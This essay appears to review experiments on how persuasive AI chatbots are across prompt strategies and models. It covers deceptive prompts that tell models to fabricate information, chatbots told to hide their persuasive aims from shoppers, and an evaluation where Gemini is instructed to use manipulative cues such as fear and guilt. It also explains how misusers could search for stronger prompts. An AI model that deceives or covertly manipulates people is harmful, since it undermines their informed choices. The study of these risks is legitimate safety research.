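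The mega prompt was less persuasive than the information prompt, which is a little surprising because the mega prompt includes the same advice about evidence. Models free to choose their own mix of strategies apparently didn't choose the best mix.

Across the four experiments, the gains for the information prompt differ by no more than chance could plausibly produce, but the losses for deep canvassing, which range from 0.68 to 3.47 points, differ by far more. The deep canvassing average of −1.53 summarizes these experiments but may not predict the result of the next one well. The table alone cannot show why the losses vary, because the experiments used different models and the first conversation covered only ten issues.

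These estimates separate the prompts but still pool the models. Going by the group sizes in the supplement, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o took part in about half of the conversations behind them, and a mixture of commercial models and open ones, some of them tiny, took part in the rest. The gain of 2.29 points is an average over all of these models, and the same study found that the information prompt helped some models more than others.

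### Instructions and behaviour

Random assignment supports a fairly simple claim about how much adding a particular text to the model's instructions changed opinions. The claim that facts persuade people better than stories do is different because it is about what the model did after receiving that text.

Suppose a storytelling prompt raises the share of conversations that contain a personal story from 20 to 70 percent, and that a story, where there is one, adds 4 points. If the prompt changes nothing else, its effect is

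(0.70 − 0.20) × 4 = 2 points.

If a model ignored a prompt to tell stories, the estimated effect of storytelling would be zero, however persuasive stories are. A small separate estimate can therefore mean that the strategy is weak or that the model is bad at carrying it out. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that their results apply to these strategies as language models use them. A human canvasser, for example, may well be better at listening than a model.

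Prompts also usually change several things at once. All seven strategy prompts in the UK experiments told the model to play a specialist canvasser and to keep to its approach throughout, and the plain prompt did neither. The gain of 2.29 points therefore includes any effect of the role and the reminder. Comparing the information prompt with the storytelling prompt, whose effect was 2.31 points smaller, largely removes this problem because both prompts include the role and the reminder. But the strategies overlap, since the norms prompt asked for statistics about local support and the deep-canvassing prompt told the model to offer evidence once it had listened.

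Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the models followed their instructions. They had GPT-4o read 1,000 conversations and score each one from 0 to 100 for the presence of every strategy. Under each prompt, the requested strategy got the highest average score. No human rater confirmed these scores, and the researchers warn that using one model to judge others may be circular.

Their count of factual claims is better evidence. GPT-4o counted the claims in each conversation that someone could check, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers. The third experiment gave these results:

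| Prompt | Claims per conversation | Gain over plain prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | 2.81 |
| Debate | 12.8 | 1.16 |
| Mega | 12.4 | 1.87 |
| Norms | 12.0 | −0.91 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.80 |
| Plain | 4.3 | 0 |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.47 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.82 |

The models followed the information prompt, making five times as many claims as under the plain one. Across all the experiments, prompts that produced more claims also tended to persuade more. The correlation was 0.77, though with only eight prompts its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion.

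That 0.30 would be the effect of one more fact if the prompts changed opinions only by changing the number of claims, but the table gives good reason to doubt that. Models made 7.6 more claims under the norms prompt than under the plain prompt. At 0.30 points per claim, this should have raised persuasion by 2.3 points, but persuasion fell by 0.9. Under deep canvassing, models made two fewer claims than under the plain prompt, which should have lowered persuasion by 0.6 points, but it fell by 3.5.

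"Most people near you agree" may be an unconvincing or annoying fact, and a model that spends half the conversation asking questions may have too little time left to argue. The experiments can't show whether either guess is right. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned followed a similar pattern to the claim counts, so the pattern probably isn't due to a quirk in how GPT-4o counted claims. But the ratings don't show which part of a prompt was responsible for its effect.

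An experiment on the number of facts would vary that number and little else. Researchers could give every model the same role and arguments, and ask for two, eight or twenty supporting facts.

### The same arguments in different forms

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, did nearly the opposite, varying the form and trying to hold the arguments constant. They ran two experiments in the United States in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on politics in school classrooms with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's starting view, or in a randomly chosen direction for most of those who had none. It used one of four strategies:

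- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and views;
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", a technique from counselling, in which it asked questions that might lead people to persuade themselves.

The strategies did not work better in that order, although the researchers had expected them to. The first three moved attitudes by similar amounts, and the motivational interview was often the weakest, with no clear effect on attitudes toward immigration. Typical effects were between 2.5 and 4 percent of the scale.

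To check what varied between the strategies, Argyle and colleagues converted everything GPT-4 wrote into numerical representations of its meaning. The full texts clustered by strategy, but one-sentence summaries of their main arguments overlapped heavily, as the researchers had hoped.

This may partly explain why their strategies performed so similarly, while those in the UK experiments differed by almost 4 points. The information prompt changed what the model said as well as how it said it. Differences in country and model, and the choice of only two issues, could also explain the contrast. Comparing a conversation with the generic message also changes both personalisation and interaction, because GPT-4 received personal details about the participant in both kinds of conversation but not for the message.

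The American results also don't show that the strategies were equally good. With about 310 people in each group, Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of roughly 1.5 to 2 points or more. If one strategy moved people 3 points, a strategy that was 27 percent better, as the information prompt was, would be ahead by only 0.8 points, and a difference that small could have gone undetected.

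### Reading strategies from transcripts

Researchers can also use a single prompt that doesn't specify a strategy, then identify which strategies the model used. This way, they don't have to divide the sample. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, which reports experiments on elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. They concluded that the models persuaded people with relevant facts and evidence, not with sophisticated psychological techniques.

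One referee of the manuscript then titled *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* objected that noting which strategies a model used gives only a correlation, and asked for an experiment that assigned strategies at random. The correlation is hard to interpret because the person being persuaded influences what the model says.

Suppose half the participants are curious. They move 12 points whatever the model says, and they ask so many questions that 80 percent of their conversations contain plenty of facts. The other half are dismissive, move 4 points whatever happens, and hear plenty of facts only 20 percent of the time. Conversations with plenty of facts then have an average effect of

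0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.4 points,

and the rest have an average effect of 5.6. Facts appear to add 4.8 points, although in this example they add nothing.

The bias can also go the other way. If models offer more evidence to people who resist, evidence will look less persuasive than it is. Adjusting for first ratings, education or trust in AI helps only as far as those measures capture curiosity and resistance. Conversation length is especially awkward to adjust for, because it depends partly on how well the persuasion is going.

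Two other referees, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu of the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that the prompts had told the models to be respectful and to rely on facts. The conversations may therefore have been polite and factual mostly because the models followed instructions. The referees also questioned the list of 27 strategies in the version they read, because it mixed the content of an argument, such as answering an objection in advance, with its manner, such as civility.

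Transcripts are still useful for checking compliance and suggesting strategies to test. The UK experiments also took their claim counts from transcripts, but the researchers compared whole groups that differed only in a randomly assigned prompt, so curious people were about equally common in each group.

### Taking a strategy away

In one test, Lin and colleagues also forbade the model to use facts, and it became less persuasive. This is stronger evidence than a correlation in transcripts, because the researchers changed the instruction. But the UK comparison tested something different, the effect of telling a model to give more facts than it normally would.

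Suppose a model shifts opinion by 4 points with no facts, 8 points with the four facts it normally uses, and 10 points with twenty. An experiment that adds an information prompt finds a gain of 2 points, while one that bans facts finds a loss of 4. Both estimates are right because the first few facts add more than the later ones, so the effect of adding or removing facts depends on how many the model already uses. A campaign deciding whether to write a better prompt needs the first estimate, and a regulator asking what would happen if chatbots could make no factual claims about candidates needs the second.

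The two tests can also differ in the other direction. A model that can't use one strategy will probably switch to another. If stories work nearly as well as facts, banning facts will make the model only slightly less persuasive, even though facts accounted for most of its effect before the ban. For the same reason, the losses from banning each strategy in turn need not add up to the model's total effect.

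A ban can also have effects beyond removing the strategy. Someone who asks "how do you know?" and gets a vague reply may trust the model less than if the subject had never come up, so part of the loss in persuasion would come from evasiveness. It would help to add a third group in which the model gives its usual number of facts but is under an equally awkward restriction, such as a ban on metaphors. Researchers should also count the claims a model makes under a ban, since it may keep making them.

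For the motivational interview in the American experiments, Argyle and colleagues told GPT-4 to ask reflective questions and not to introduce new arguments. The interview's poor results might mean that the questions were ineffective, or that they worked but new arguments would have worked better. Testing each instruction separately would require four groups: neither instruction, questions only, ban on new arguments only, and both.

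### Telling the model to deceive

In the second UK experiment, Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, received either the information prompt or a deceptive version that also told it to use fabricated information. The deceptive version was 0.73 points less persuasive, with an interval from −1.74 to 0.28. If the two prompts were equally persuasive, a difference at least this large would occur about 16% of the time (p = .157). The result is compatible with no difference, but the deceptive instruction seems unlikely to have increased persuasion by even half a point.

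It is much weaker evidence about lying, because Llama apparently made little use of its permission to invent things. An AI fact-checker rated 73 percent of Llama's claims under the deceptive prompt as accurate, only 2.5 points fewer than under the ordinary information prompt. In the third experiment, the ordinary information prompt, which asks for a lot of facts, lowered the accuracy of the March 2025 version of GPT-4o by far more, from 78 percent under the other prompts to 62 percent.

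An enhanced version of Llama may also have skewed the comparison. The group sizes in the supplement suggest that nearly a quarter of the people in the ordinary information prompt group talked to this version, in which a second model picked the most persuasive of 12 draft replies. The enhancement added about 2 points to Llama's effect elsewhere in the experiment, so it could account for about half a point of the 0.73 unless the analysis adjusted for it.

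Anthropic's 2024 study found its deceptive prompt to be the most persuasive of four. None of the other three prompts asked for many facts, so the deceptive one may have worked partly by adding what looked like evidence. The UK experiment added deception to a prompt that already demanded evidence, so deception had less to add. The two studies also differ in format, models and control group, so this is only one of several possible explanations for their different results.

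An analysis across all the conditions in the UK experiments found no sign that false claims persuade better than true ones. With the total number of claims held constant, conditions with more false claims were never significantly more persuasive. In the first set of conversations, they were much less persuasive, by 3.45 points for each additional false claim. That difference is too large to be explained by false claims that most participants probably didn't notice. The smallest models in that set made the least accurate claims, and they may have been unconvincing for other reasons.

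### Smaller groups and wider intervals

Separate estimates need many more people than an average does. The UK experiments had about 10,000 conversations for each prompt. Their standard errors imply that individual answers, after adjustment for first ratings, have a spread of about 16 points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of d points between two prompts at the usual 5 percent threshold, a study needs roughly

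n = 15.7 × s²/d²

people under each prompt, where s is that spread. Detecting the information prompt's advantage of 2.29 points over the plain prompt takes about 770 people per prompt, or some 6,200 for all eight. Detecting the mega prompt's advantage of 1.37 takes 2,100 per prompt, and separating the information prompt from the mega prompt takes 4,700. A study that wants such estimates for each of several models needs these numbers for every model.

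Researchers can estimate each strategy's effect slightly more precisely by making the plain-prompt group larger than the others, because every strategy is compared with it. With seven strategies, the most efficient design for these comparisons gives the plain prompt √7, or about 2.6, times as many people as each strategy. For the same total sample, this makes the standard error of each comparison about 9 percent smaller than equal groups would. But it makes comparisons between two strategies about 10 percent less precise, so it suits studies mainly meant to test whether each strategy beats the plain prompt.

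### Correcting for several comparisons

Testing each prompt separately also raises the chance of a false positive. If eight prompts make no difference and a researcher runs an independent test of each at the 5 percent level, the chance that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent. The chance is somewhat lower when the tests share a comparison group, because random variation in that group affects all of them together.

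The third UK experiment has seven comparisons with the plain prompt, and the deception test from the second experiment brings the total to eight. The p-values are below .001 for information, mega, moral reframing and deep canvassing, .014 for debate, .049 for norms, .091 for storytelling and .157 for deception. Six of the eight are significant without a correction for multiple comparisons.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. The threshold here is .05/8, or .00625, and only the first four results pass. Holm's method gives the same protection against even one false positive but is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with .05/8, the next with .05/7, and so on until one fails. Debate comes fifth, so its threshold is .05/4, or .0125, and its p-value is slightly too high to pass.

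The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings below 5 percent. It finds the largest p-value no greater than its rank times .05/8, then accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. Debate's threshold is now 5 × .05/8, or .031, so it passes. Norms has a threshold of .0375 and fails.

The norms result, a loss of 0.91 points, therefore fails all three corrections, and whether the debate result holds depends on which kind of error matters more. A campaign that can easily retest a promising prompt might prefer Benjamini–Hochberg, while a researcher about to announce that a strategy backfires should probably use Holm for its stronger protection against false positives.

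The main findings still hold when the four sets of conversations are combined. All five average gains and losses that were significant before correction remain significant even after the Bonferroni correction for eight tests. The intervals get wider because, to cover eight comparisons at once, each must extend 2.73 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. The interval for the information prompt, for example, changes from 1.84–2.75 to about 1.66–2.92.

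Researchers disagree about whether to correct for multiple comparisons at all, and the question came up in the review of Lin and colleagues' manuscript. They had cited a blog post which, according to one referee, argues that a study testing a single planned hypothesis needs no correction. The referee replied that the supplement contained more than 40 models, and that one result, with a p-value of .038, would not remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

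Both positions are reasonable for the cases they describe. A researcher who plans in advance to test whether the information prompt beats the plain one can use the ordinary significance threshold for that test, however many other prompts the study includes. A researcher who tests seven strategies and then writes about the significant ones needs to correct for multiple comparisons.

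## When the best prompt differs between models

The information prompt's gain of 2.29 points in the UK experiments is an average over many models. Two American experiments by Chen and colleagues, with 19,145 participants and seven models, suggest that the prompt can change which model ranks first, which could not happen if it helped every model equally.

In August 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4 argued either for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state tuition at state colleges or against raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 argued against participants' existing views on the same two issues. Each participant got a randomly assigned model and prompt. The information prompt came from the UK experiments.

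### Four rankings from one experiment

The table shows the November results on the yes-or-no measure, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Prompts combined | Better prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 (5.4) | 20.3 (5.2) | 18.7 (5.1) | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 (4.0) | 11.0 (2.9) | 15.6 (2.9) | 20.4 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 (4.7) | 13.6 (3.7) | 14.7 (4.2) | 15.9 |
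| Grok 4 | 10.4 (2.3) | 13.7 (4.0) | 11.8 (3.0) | 13.7 |

Claude comes first in the combined column, the paper's headline ranking. GPT-5 comes first under the plain prompt and last under the information prompt. If each model gets its better prompt, Claude and GPT-5 tie. Grok is second under the information prompt, a tenth of a point ahead of Gemini, and last in the other three rankings.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the ranking is stable, with Claude generally first and Grok consistently last. This fairly describes the combined figures, but not the results under each prompt. They had noticed this themselves, and when they asked another model to analyse the conversations, they told it that GPT and Claude swap places depending on the prompt.

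Claude's combined lead also depends on weighting the two prompts equally. Claude trails GPT-5 by 3.0 points under the plain prompt and leads by 9.3 under the information prompt, so the two would tie if about 24 percent of conversations used the information prompt. If real users rarely ask for much evidence, GPT-5 would be the more persuasive model in practice, by these estimates.

### Bigger gaps and reversed rankings

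An interaction between model and prompt can reverse the models' ranking or only change the size of one model's lead. With two prompts, the gap between two models under each prompt equals their average gap plus or minus half the interaction. The ranking therefore reverses only if half the interaction is larger than the average gap.

Claude leads GPT-5 by 3.15 points on average, and the interaction is 12.3 points. Half of 12.3 is 6.15, so Claude leads by 3.15 + 6.15 = 9.3 points under one prompt and trails by 6.15 − 3.15 = 3.0 points under the other. Claude's lead over Grok is 7.0 points under the plain prompt and 6.6 under the information prompt, so the combined figures describe that comparison well.

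Pooling is therefore most likely to hide a reversal when two models have similar averages. Readers of a ranking are also most likely to argue about the order of such models.

### How certain is the reversal?

The standard errors in the table are a poor guide to differences between models because of how Chen and colleagues pooled the results. Going by those standard errors, hardly any of the differences are certain. For example, Claude's combined lead over GPT-5 is 3.1 points, with a simple standard error of √(5.1² + 2.9²), or 5.9.

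Each figure in the table combines four results, one for each position on each issue. The researchers had preregistered a fixed-effect method, which assumes that a model has the same true effect in all four cases and gives more weight to the more precise results. They switched to a random-effects method, which lets the true effect vary and counts that variation as uncertainty. They disclose the switch in a footnote and say it doesn't change their findings.

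The switch is reasonable because the effects vary. Claude moved people 31.4 points when arguing for in-state tuition and 7.1 when arguing against it. Applying the preregistered method to the published figures gives combined effects of about 17.8 points for Claude, 15.0 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini and 11.4 for Grok. The order is the same, but the standard errors fall to about 1.1. They are smaller because they cover only these four cases, while the random-effects standard errors are meant to allow for other issues and positions too, although four cases are very few for that purpose.

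Much of the variation between cases is common to all the models. Every model did best when arguing for in-state tuition and worst when arguing against it. Comparing the models within each case removes this shared variation:

| Model's position | Claude, plain | GPT-5, plain | Claude, information | GPT-5, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against in-state tuition | 8.1 | 10.1 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| For in-state tuition | 32.7 | 25.9 | 31.1 | 19.1 |
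| Against a higher minimum wage | 12.7 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 9.9 |
| For a higher minimum wage | 16.1 | 28.4 | 25.0 | 6.4 |

GPT-5 did worse with the information prompt in all four cases. Claude did better with it only on the minimum wage. In a precision-weighted average of the four cases, the prompt's effect was 11.6 points higher for Claude than for GPT-5, with a standard error of 2.2, so its effect almost certainly depends on the model.

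A reversal also requires Claude to be ahead under one prompt and GPT-5 under the other. Under the information prompt, Claude's weighted lead is 8.8 points, with an interval from 5.7 to 11.9. Under the plain prompt, GPT-5's lead is 2.8 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 5.9, and Claude was well ahead when arguing for in-state tuition. Claude is very probably more persuasive with the information prompt, but GPT-5's lead with the plain prompt could be chance.

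These intervals may be too narrow. In three of the four cases, the published standard error for a single prompt is about the same as the one for both prompts together, although each prompt had only half the people. If the standard errors were twice as large, the intervals for the interaction and for Claude's lead under the information prompt would still exclude zero, but GPT-5's lead under the plain prompt would be even less certain.

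### The same drop in an earlier GPT model

In the August experiment, the information prompt reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points, while the other three models gained between 0.7 and 1.8 points. Claude ranked first under both prompts, and GPT-4.1 fell from second to last. On the full five-point scale, GPT-4.1 ranked first under the plain prompt, with an effect of 0.593 scale points compared with Claude's 0.564, but under the information prompt GPT-4.1 was level with Grok in last place.

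The two GPT-4.1 effects have standard errors of 1.2 and 1.1 points, which suggests a standard error of √(1.2² + 1.1²), or 1.6, for the drop of 4.4. That formula assumes that the two estimates are independent, but both subtract the average of the same control group. If that group happened to end up unusually favourable to the model's position, both effects would come out too low, and the difference between them would be unaffected:

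(plain − control) − (information − control) = plain − information.

The simple formula therefore counts the control group's error twice when it should leave it out. Chen and colleagues report each effect relative to the control group, not the direct difference between prompts, but their group sizes allow a rough correction. GPT-4.1 had about 485 participants for each combination of issue and prompt, and the minimum wage control group had 2,009. If answers vary equally in every group, and the tuition control group was about as large, the control group accounts for about a fifth of each effect's variance. Removing it reduces the standard error to about 1.5 points and gives an interval for the drop of 1.5 to 7.3 points.

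The correction is small because the control group was large. If the control group were the same size as each prompt group, the simple standard error would be 41 percent too big, which could easily hide a real difference between prompts.

GPT-4.1 might have stood out in August partly by chance, since one of four models has to have the worst result. The November experiment was a fresh test with a newer GPT model, and the drop was larger.

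### Interactions in the UK experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues also preregistered tests of whether the information prompt helped some models more than others. They compared it with the other seven prompts taken together, and used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as the reference model. In their third experiment, the persuasive effects in percentage points were:

| Model | Other prompts | Information prompt | Gain | Extra gain over older GPT-4o (95% interval) |
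|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 8.52 | 10.37 | 1.85 | – |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 11.84 | 15.37 | 3.53 | 1.71 (−0.04 to 3.47) |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.49 | 15.51 | 5.02 | 3.15 (1.35 to 4.94) |
| Grok 3 | 9.00 | 11.81 | 2.81 | 0.95 (−1.41 to 3.31) |

The last column comes from separate regressions, so its values differ slightly from what you get by subtracting the gains. The paper's methods section reports that the interactions for the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are significant at the 5 percent level. The supplement supports this for GPT-4.5, but gives a p-value of .056 for the newer GPT-4o, or .122 when first ratings replace missing final ones. The evidence that the prompt helped more is strong for GPT-4.5 but only suggestive for the newer GPT-4o.

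These interactions mostly widen gaps. GPT-4.5 led the older GPT-4o by about 2 points under the other prompts and by about 5 under the information prompt. The newer GPT-4o's 1.35-point lead over GPT-4.5 disappeared under the information prompt, but GPT-4.5's resulting 0.14-point lead is far too small to count as a reversal.

### Why the experiments disagree

In the UK, the information prompt helped all four of these models, three of them from OpenAI. In the United States, it made two other OpenAI models less persuasive, and Chen and colleagues found no overall advantage for it. They suggest that their results differ from earlier ones because they tested different models, or because Lin and colleagues, who had also found that facts matter, did so by forbidding the model to use them, which may have made it worse in other ways. The second reason cannot explain the disagreement with the UK experiments,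 which used the same information prompt as Chen and colleagues.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of outcome. The American experiments found no overall advantage on a yes-or-no measure, while the UK experiments used a rating scale. On the American five-point scale, the information prompt did better for both issues in both experiments. Converted to a scale from 0 to 100, its average gain was about 1 point, with an interval from roughly 0 to 2. This is still less than the 2.29 points in the UK, but the difference is much smaller than the yes-or-no result suggests.

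Most of the remaining difference comes from the GPT models. On the same converted scale, the other three models gained an average of 2.0 points in August and 3.1 in November, close to the UK figure. GPT-4.1 lost 2.4 points and GPT-5 lost 5.9.

Which prompt works better for a given model can depend on the outcome measured. Gemini 3 lost 2.3 points with the information prompt on the yes-or-no measure but gained about 1.5 on the converted scale. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first petition experiment, an information prompt had nearly three times the effect of other prompts on support for a petition, but a similar effect on signing it. A prompt chosen for its effect on attitudes may therefore be a poor choice for changing behaviour.

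No model appeared in both studies, so differences between the models could plausibly explain the GPT results, but that leaves open what the relevant difference was. It can't simply be that OpenAI's models handle facts badly, since GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 did better with the information prompt.

The plain prompts also differed. The UK plain prompt told the model to hide its aim, as the information prompt did. The American plain prompt didn't, but it asked for concise replies in plain text, which the information prompt left out. Switching from the American plain prompt to the information prompt therefore removed an instruction to be brief and added one to provide evidence.

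This could matter for GPT-5 in particular. It wrote 1,096 words in its median conversation, compared with 562 to 769 for the other models, and people wrote less to it than to any of the others. The survey also moved participants on after 500 seconds. If GPT-5 responded to the information prompt with long lists of studies, people may have skimmed them or run out of time. We can't confirm this from the word counts, because they combine both prompts. Adding the request for brevity to the information prompt would be an easy way to test it.

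The conversations rule out the explanation that GPT-5 ignored the instruction. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate each conversation from 1 to 5 on ten strategies. GPT-5's average rating for citing sources and numbers rose from 1.8 under the plain prompt to 4.8 under the information prompt. It also asked fewer questions about the person's situation (the average rating fell from 4.0 to 2.8) and was less likely to suggest actions such as contacting a politician (1.8 to 1.2).

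Suggesting actions was the strategy most strongly associated with persuasion, at 0.38 scale points for each extra rating point. Multiplying this by the fall of 0.6 gives 0.23, almost exactly GPT-5's loss on the five-point scale. This match doesn't show that the fall caused the loss, because the 0.38 is another correlation from transcripts, and models may suggest actions mainly to people they have already persuaded. In one of the paper's example conversations, the chatbot urges the participant to contact their representatives just after remarking that the two of them agree. The researchers warn against reading these associations as causal. They could not run the same analysis for GPT-4.1 because they lost its conversations to a technical fault.

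To find out which explanation is right, researchers would need to test the same models with plain prompts and with the information prompt, each with and without the request for brevity. Ideally they would include one GPT model from each study.

### Interactions need large samples

Such an experiment would have to be large. The interaction is the difference between the prompt's effect in one model and its effect in the other, so its estimate contains the sampling error of four groups. With n people in each combination of two models and two prompts, and a standard deviation of s within each group, the standard error of the interaction is 2s/√n. The standard error of the prompt's average effect across both models is half that, s/√n. Detecting an interaction therefore takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

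With a spread of 16 points, as in the UK experiments, a study needs about 2,000 people in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average prompt effect of 2 points. For the same chance of detecting an interaction, it needs about 8,000 people if the interaction is 2 points and about 32,000 if it is 1 point. Testing more models or prompts requires more people.

In the second UK experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated GPT-4.5's extra gain from the information prompt at 2.53 points (p = .141). In the third, which had about four times as many people in this comparison, the estimate was 3.15 points (p < .001). The estimates are only 0.6 points apart, although counting significant results would make the experiments seem to disagree. The smaller experiment couldn't measure the interaction precisely.

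Comparisons between models have the same problem. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested five leading models as shopping assistants that promoted sponsored products, and found no significant difference between any two models in any condition. In one condition, 55.5 percent of participants chose a sponsored product, with a standard error of 2.5 points, which implies roughly 400 participants. If the five models had equal shares, each talked to about 80 of them, and the standard error of the difference between two models was about 8 points. A difference would have had to exceed 15 points to be significant, even before the correction for multiple comparisons. The study can therefore rule out very large differences between models, but it could easily have missed differences of 5 or 10 points.

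### When pooling is justified

A non-significant interaction therefore does not justify concluding that a pooled ranking holds under every prompt. The Grok 3 interaction in the UK has a p-value of .43, but its interval runs from −1.41 to 3.31. The information prompt may help Grok 3 less than it helps the older GPT-4o, or it may help Grok 3 more than GPT-4o by a margin even larger than the 3.15 points estimated for GPT-4.5.

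Researchers who want to show that an interaction is small should decide in advance how large it would have to be to matter, then check that the confidence interval excludes effects that large in either direction. Suppose interactions of less than 1 point don't matter. With a standard deviation of 16 points, a study needs about 3,900 people in each of the four groups for a 95 percent interval to fit between −1 and 1, even if the estimate is exactly zero. Few studies are that large, so most will have to report the interaction with its interval and leave open whether it is small.

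How large an interaction must be to matter also depends on the lead it would have to reverse. If one prompt beats another by 7 points on average across two models, an interaction of 3 points can't change which prompt is better for either model, because it moves the lead by only 1.5 points in each direction. If the average lead were 1 point, the same interaction would reverse it for one of the models.

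An average with weights fixed in advance doesn't need a test for interactions, since it measures average performance over those prompts whether or not the models respond to them differently. The test matters when researchers want to claim that one model is better under every prompt, or to use precision weights, which assume that the prompts have similar effects. Pooling only if the test is non-significant makes things worse, because small studies will nearly always get a non-significant result, and their pooled intervals will leave out the uncertainty about an interaction they were too small to detect.

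## Measuring a model by its strongest prompt

If the best prompt differs from model to model, one solution is to compare the models with each using its own best prompt. In Chen and colleagues' November experiment, this approach removes Claude's lead over GPT-5. People who assess models for safety have a particular reason to want this estimate, because they worry less about typical users than about someone trying hard to misuse the model.

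### The argument from misuse

The argument has three premises:

1. A determined misuser can try many prompts.
2. The misuser will find out which prompt persuades best and keep using it.
3. A safety assessment should put an upper limit on what that person could achieve.

If all three hold, an average over prompts understates the danger, as it did for model B in the earlier example.

Trying prompts takes little effort, and the more prompts people try, the better the best one will be. In the UK experiments, the eight prompts had an average effect of about 8.7 points, with a standard deviation of about 1.2. Suppose the true effects of other prompts follow a normal distribution with the same average and spread. The expected best of K prompts is then 8.7 + 1.2c, where c is the expected highest value among K random draws from a standard normal distribution.

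| Prompts tried | c | Expected best effect |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.42 | 10.4 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 10.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 11.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 12.6 |

The information prompt was the actual best of the eight, with an effect of 10.6 points. The increase in the table is real, unlike the overstatement that comes from picking the highest of several noisy estimates. The increase slows as more prompts are added, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than a point. The table's figures may be too low, because a skilled misuser would deliberately write better prompts instead of drawing them at random.

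### Finding out what works

A misuser who wants donations or sales can count them to see how well a prompt works, but one who wants to shift opinion on tax policy gets much less feedback. Measuring opinion precisely enough to tell two similarly good prompts apart can take thousands of people per prompt.

Even poor feedback helps, though. Suppose a misuser tests several prompts on n people each and keeps the one with the highest average. The expected gain over a randomly chosen prompt is

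c × t² / √(t² + s²/n),

where t is the standard deviation of the prompts' true effects and s is the spread of individual answers. With eight prompts, a t of 1.2 and an s of 16, perfect feedback would be worth 1.7 points. Testing each prompt on 100 people gives an expected gain of 1.0 points, and testing each on ten people still gives 0.4. A misuser could also skip the testing and copy the information prompt from published research.

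A misuser's choice of prompt also depends on their other goals. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, shoppers chose a sponsored book 26.8 percent of the time when the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, and 61.2 percent when it was instructed to persuade. When it was also told to hide that aim, the figure fell to 40.7 percent, but fewer shoppers noticed any bias (14.6 percent instead of 22.3). A company that fears exposure might well prefer the weaker prompt, and the best-prompt estimate would then overstate how persuasive its chatbot is.

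### Why the highest result is not an upper limit

The third premise requires an upper limit, but the best tested prompt cannot establish one because someone may find a better prompt. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes found hidden abilities in models long after the models were released.

Misusers can also make a model more persuasive without changing the prompt, and a study that varies only the prompt would miss those gains. Elicitation means trying to get a model to show the most it can do. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists techniques other than prompting, such as giving the model tools, generating several replies and choosing the best, or having copies of the model criticise each other. In the UK experiments, choosing among draft replies helped Llama nearly as much as the information prompt helped models on average.

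It is also unclear whose limit the assessment should estimate. The AI Security Institute suggests matching elicitation to malicious actors with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. For persuasion, this could mean one plain prompt for a casual misuser, the best published strategy for a campaign, and a specially trained model with reply selection for a government. Reporting all three results would be more informative than reporting a single maximum, which depends mostly on how much effort the evaluators made.

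### Unequal effort

A model can also look more dangerous than another because evaluators tried more prompts on it. Suppose two models are identical, with the average and spread used above, but evaluators try four prompts on one and 20 on the other. The expected best effects are 9.9 and 10.9 points, so the second model appears one point more persuasive. A company could create such a gap unintentionally by testing its own new model more intensively than a rival's.

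Using the same prompts for both models does not fully solve the problem, since a shared list can still favour the model researchers used when drafting it. The AI Security Institute warns that current elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models. The information prompt made most models more persuasive but made GPT-5 less so. For the misuse question, it would be fairer to give each model the same budget, such as 20 candidate prompts and the same number of test participants, and let evaluators tailor the prompts to each model. They should report the budget with the result.

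### When the model is told to manipulate, and when it has only a goal

How persuasive a model can be when someone pushes it and how it behaves when it has a goal but no instructions on method are separate questions. Google DeepMind measured them separately for its model Gemini 3 Pro in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports nine studies on public policy, investments and health supplements, with 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India.

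Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. A third then read one-sided information cards, while the others talked with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. The "explicit steering" prompt listed specific manipulative cues for it to use, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The "non-explicit steering" prompt gave it the goal but no such cues, and prohibited deceiving people or inventing misinformation.

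The table shows the percentage of people with each outcome, calculated from the published counts. "Switched sides" counts people who started on the other side of the midpoint and crossed it. "View strengthened" counts those among the rest who moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31 | 46 | 49 |
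| Policy: view strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: agreed to donate | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: switched sides | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: view strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
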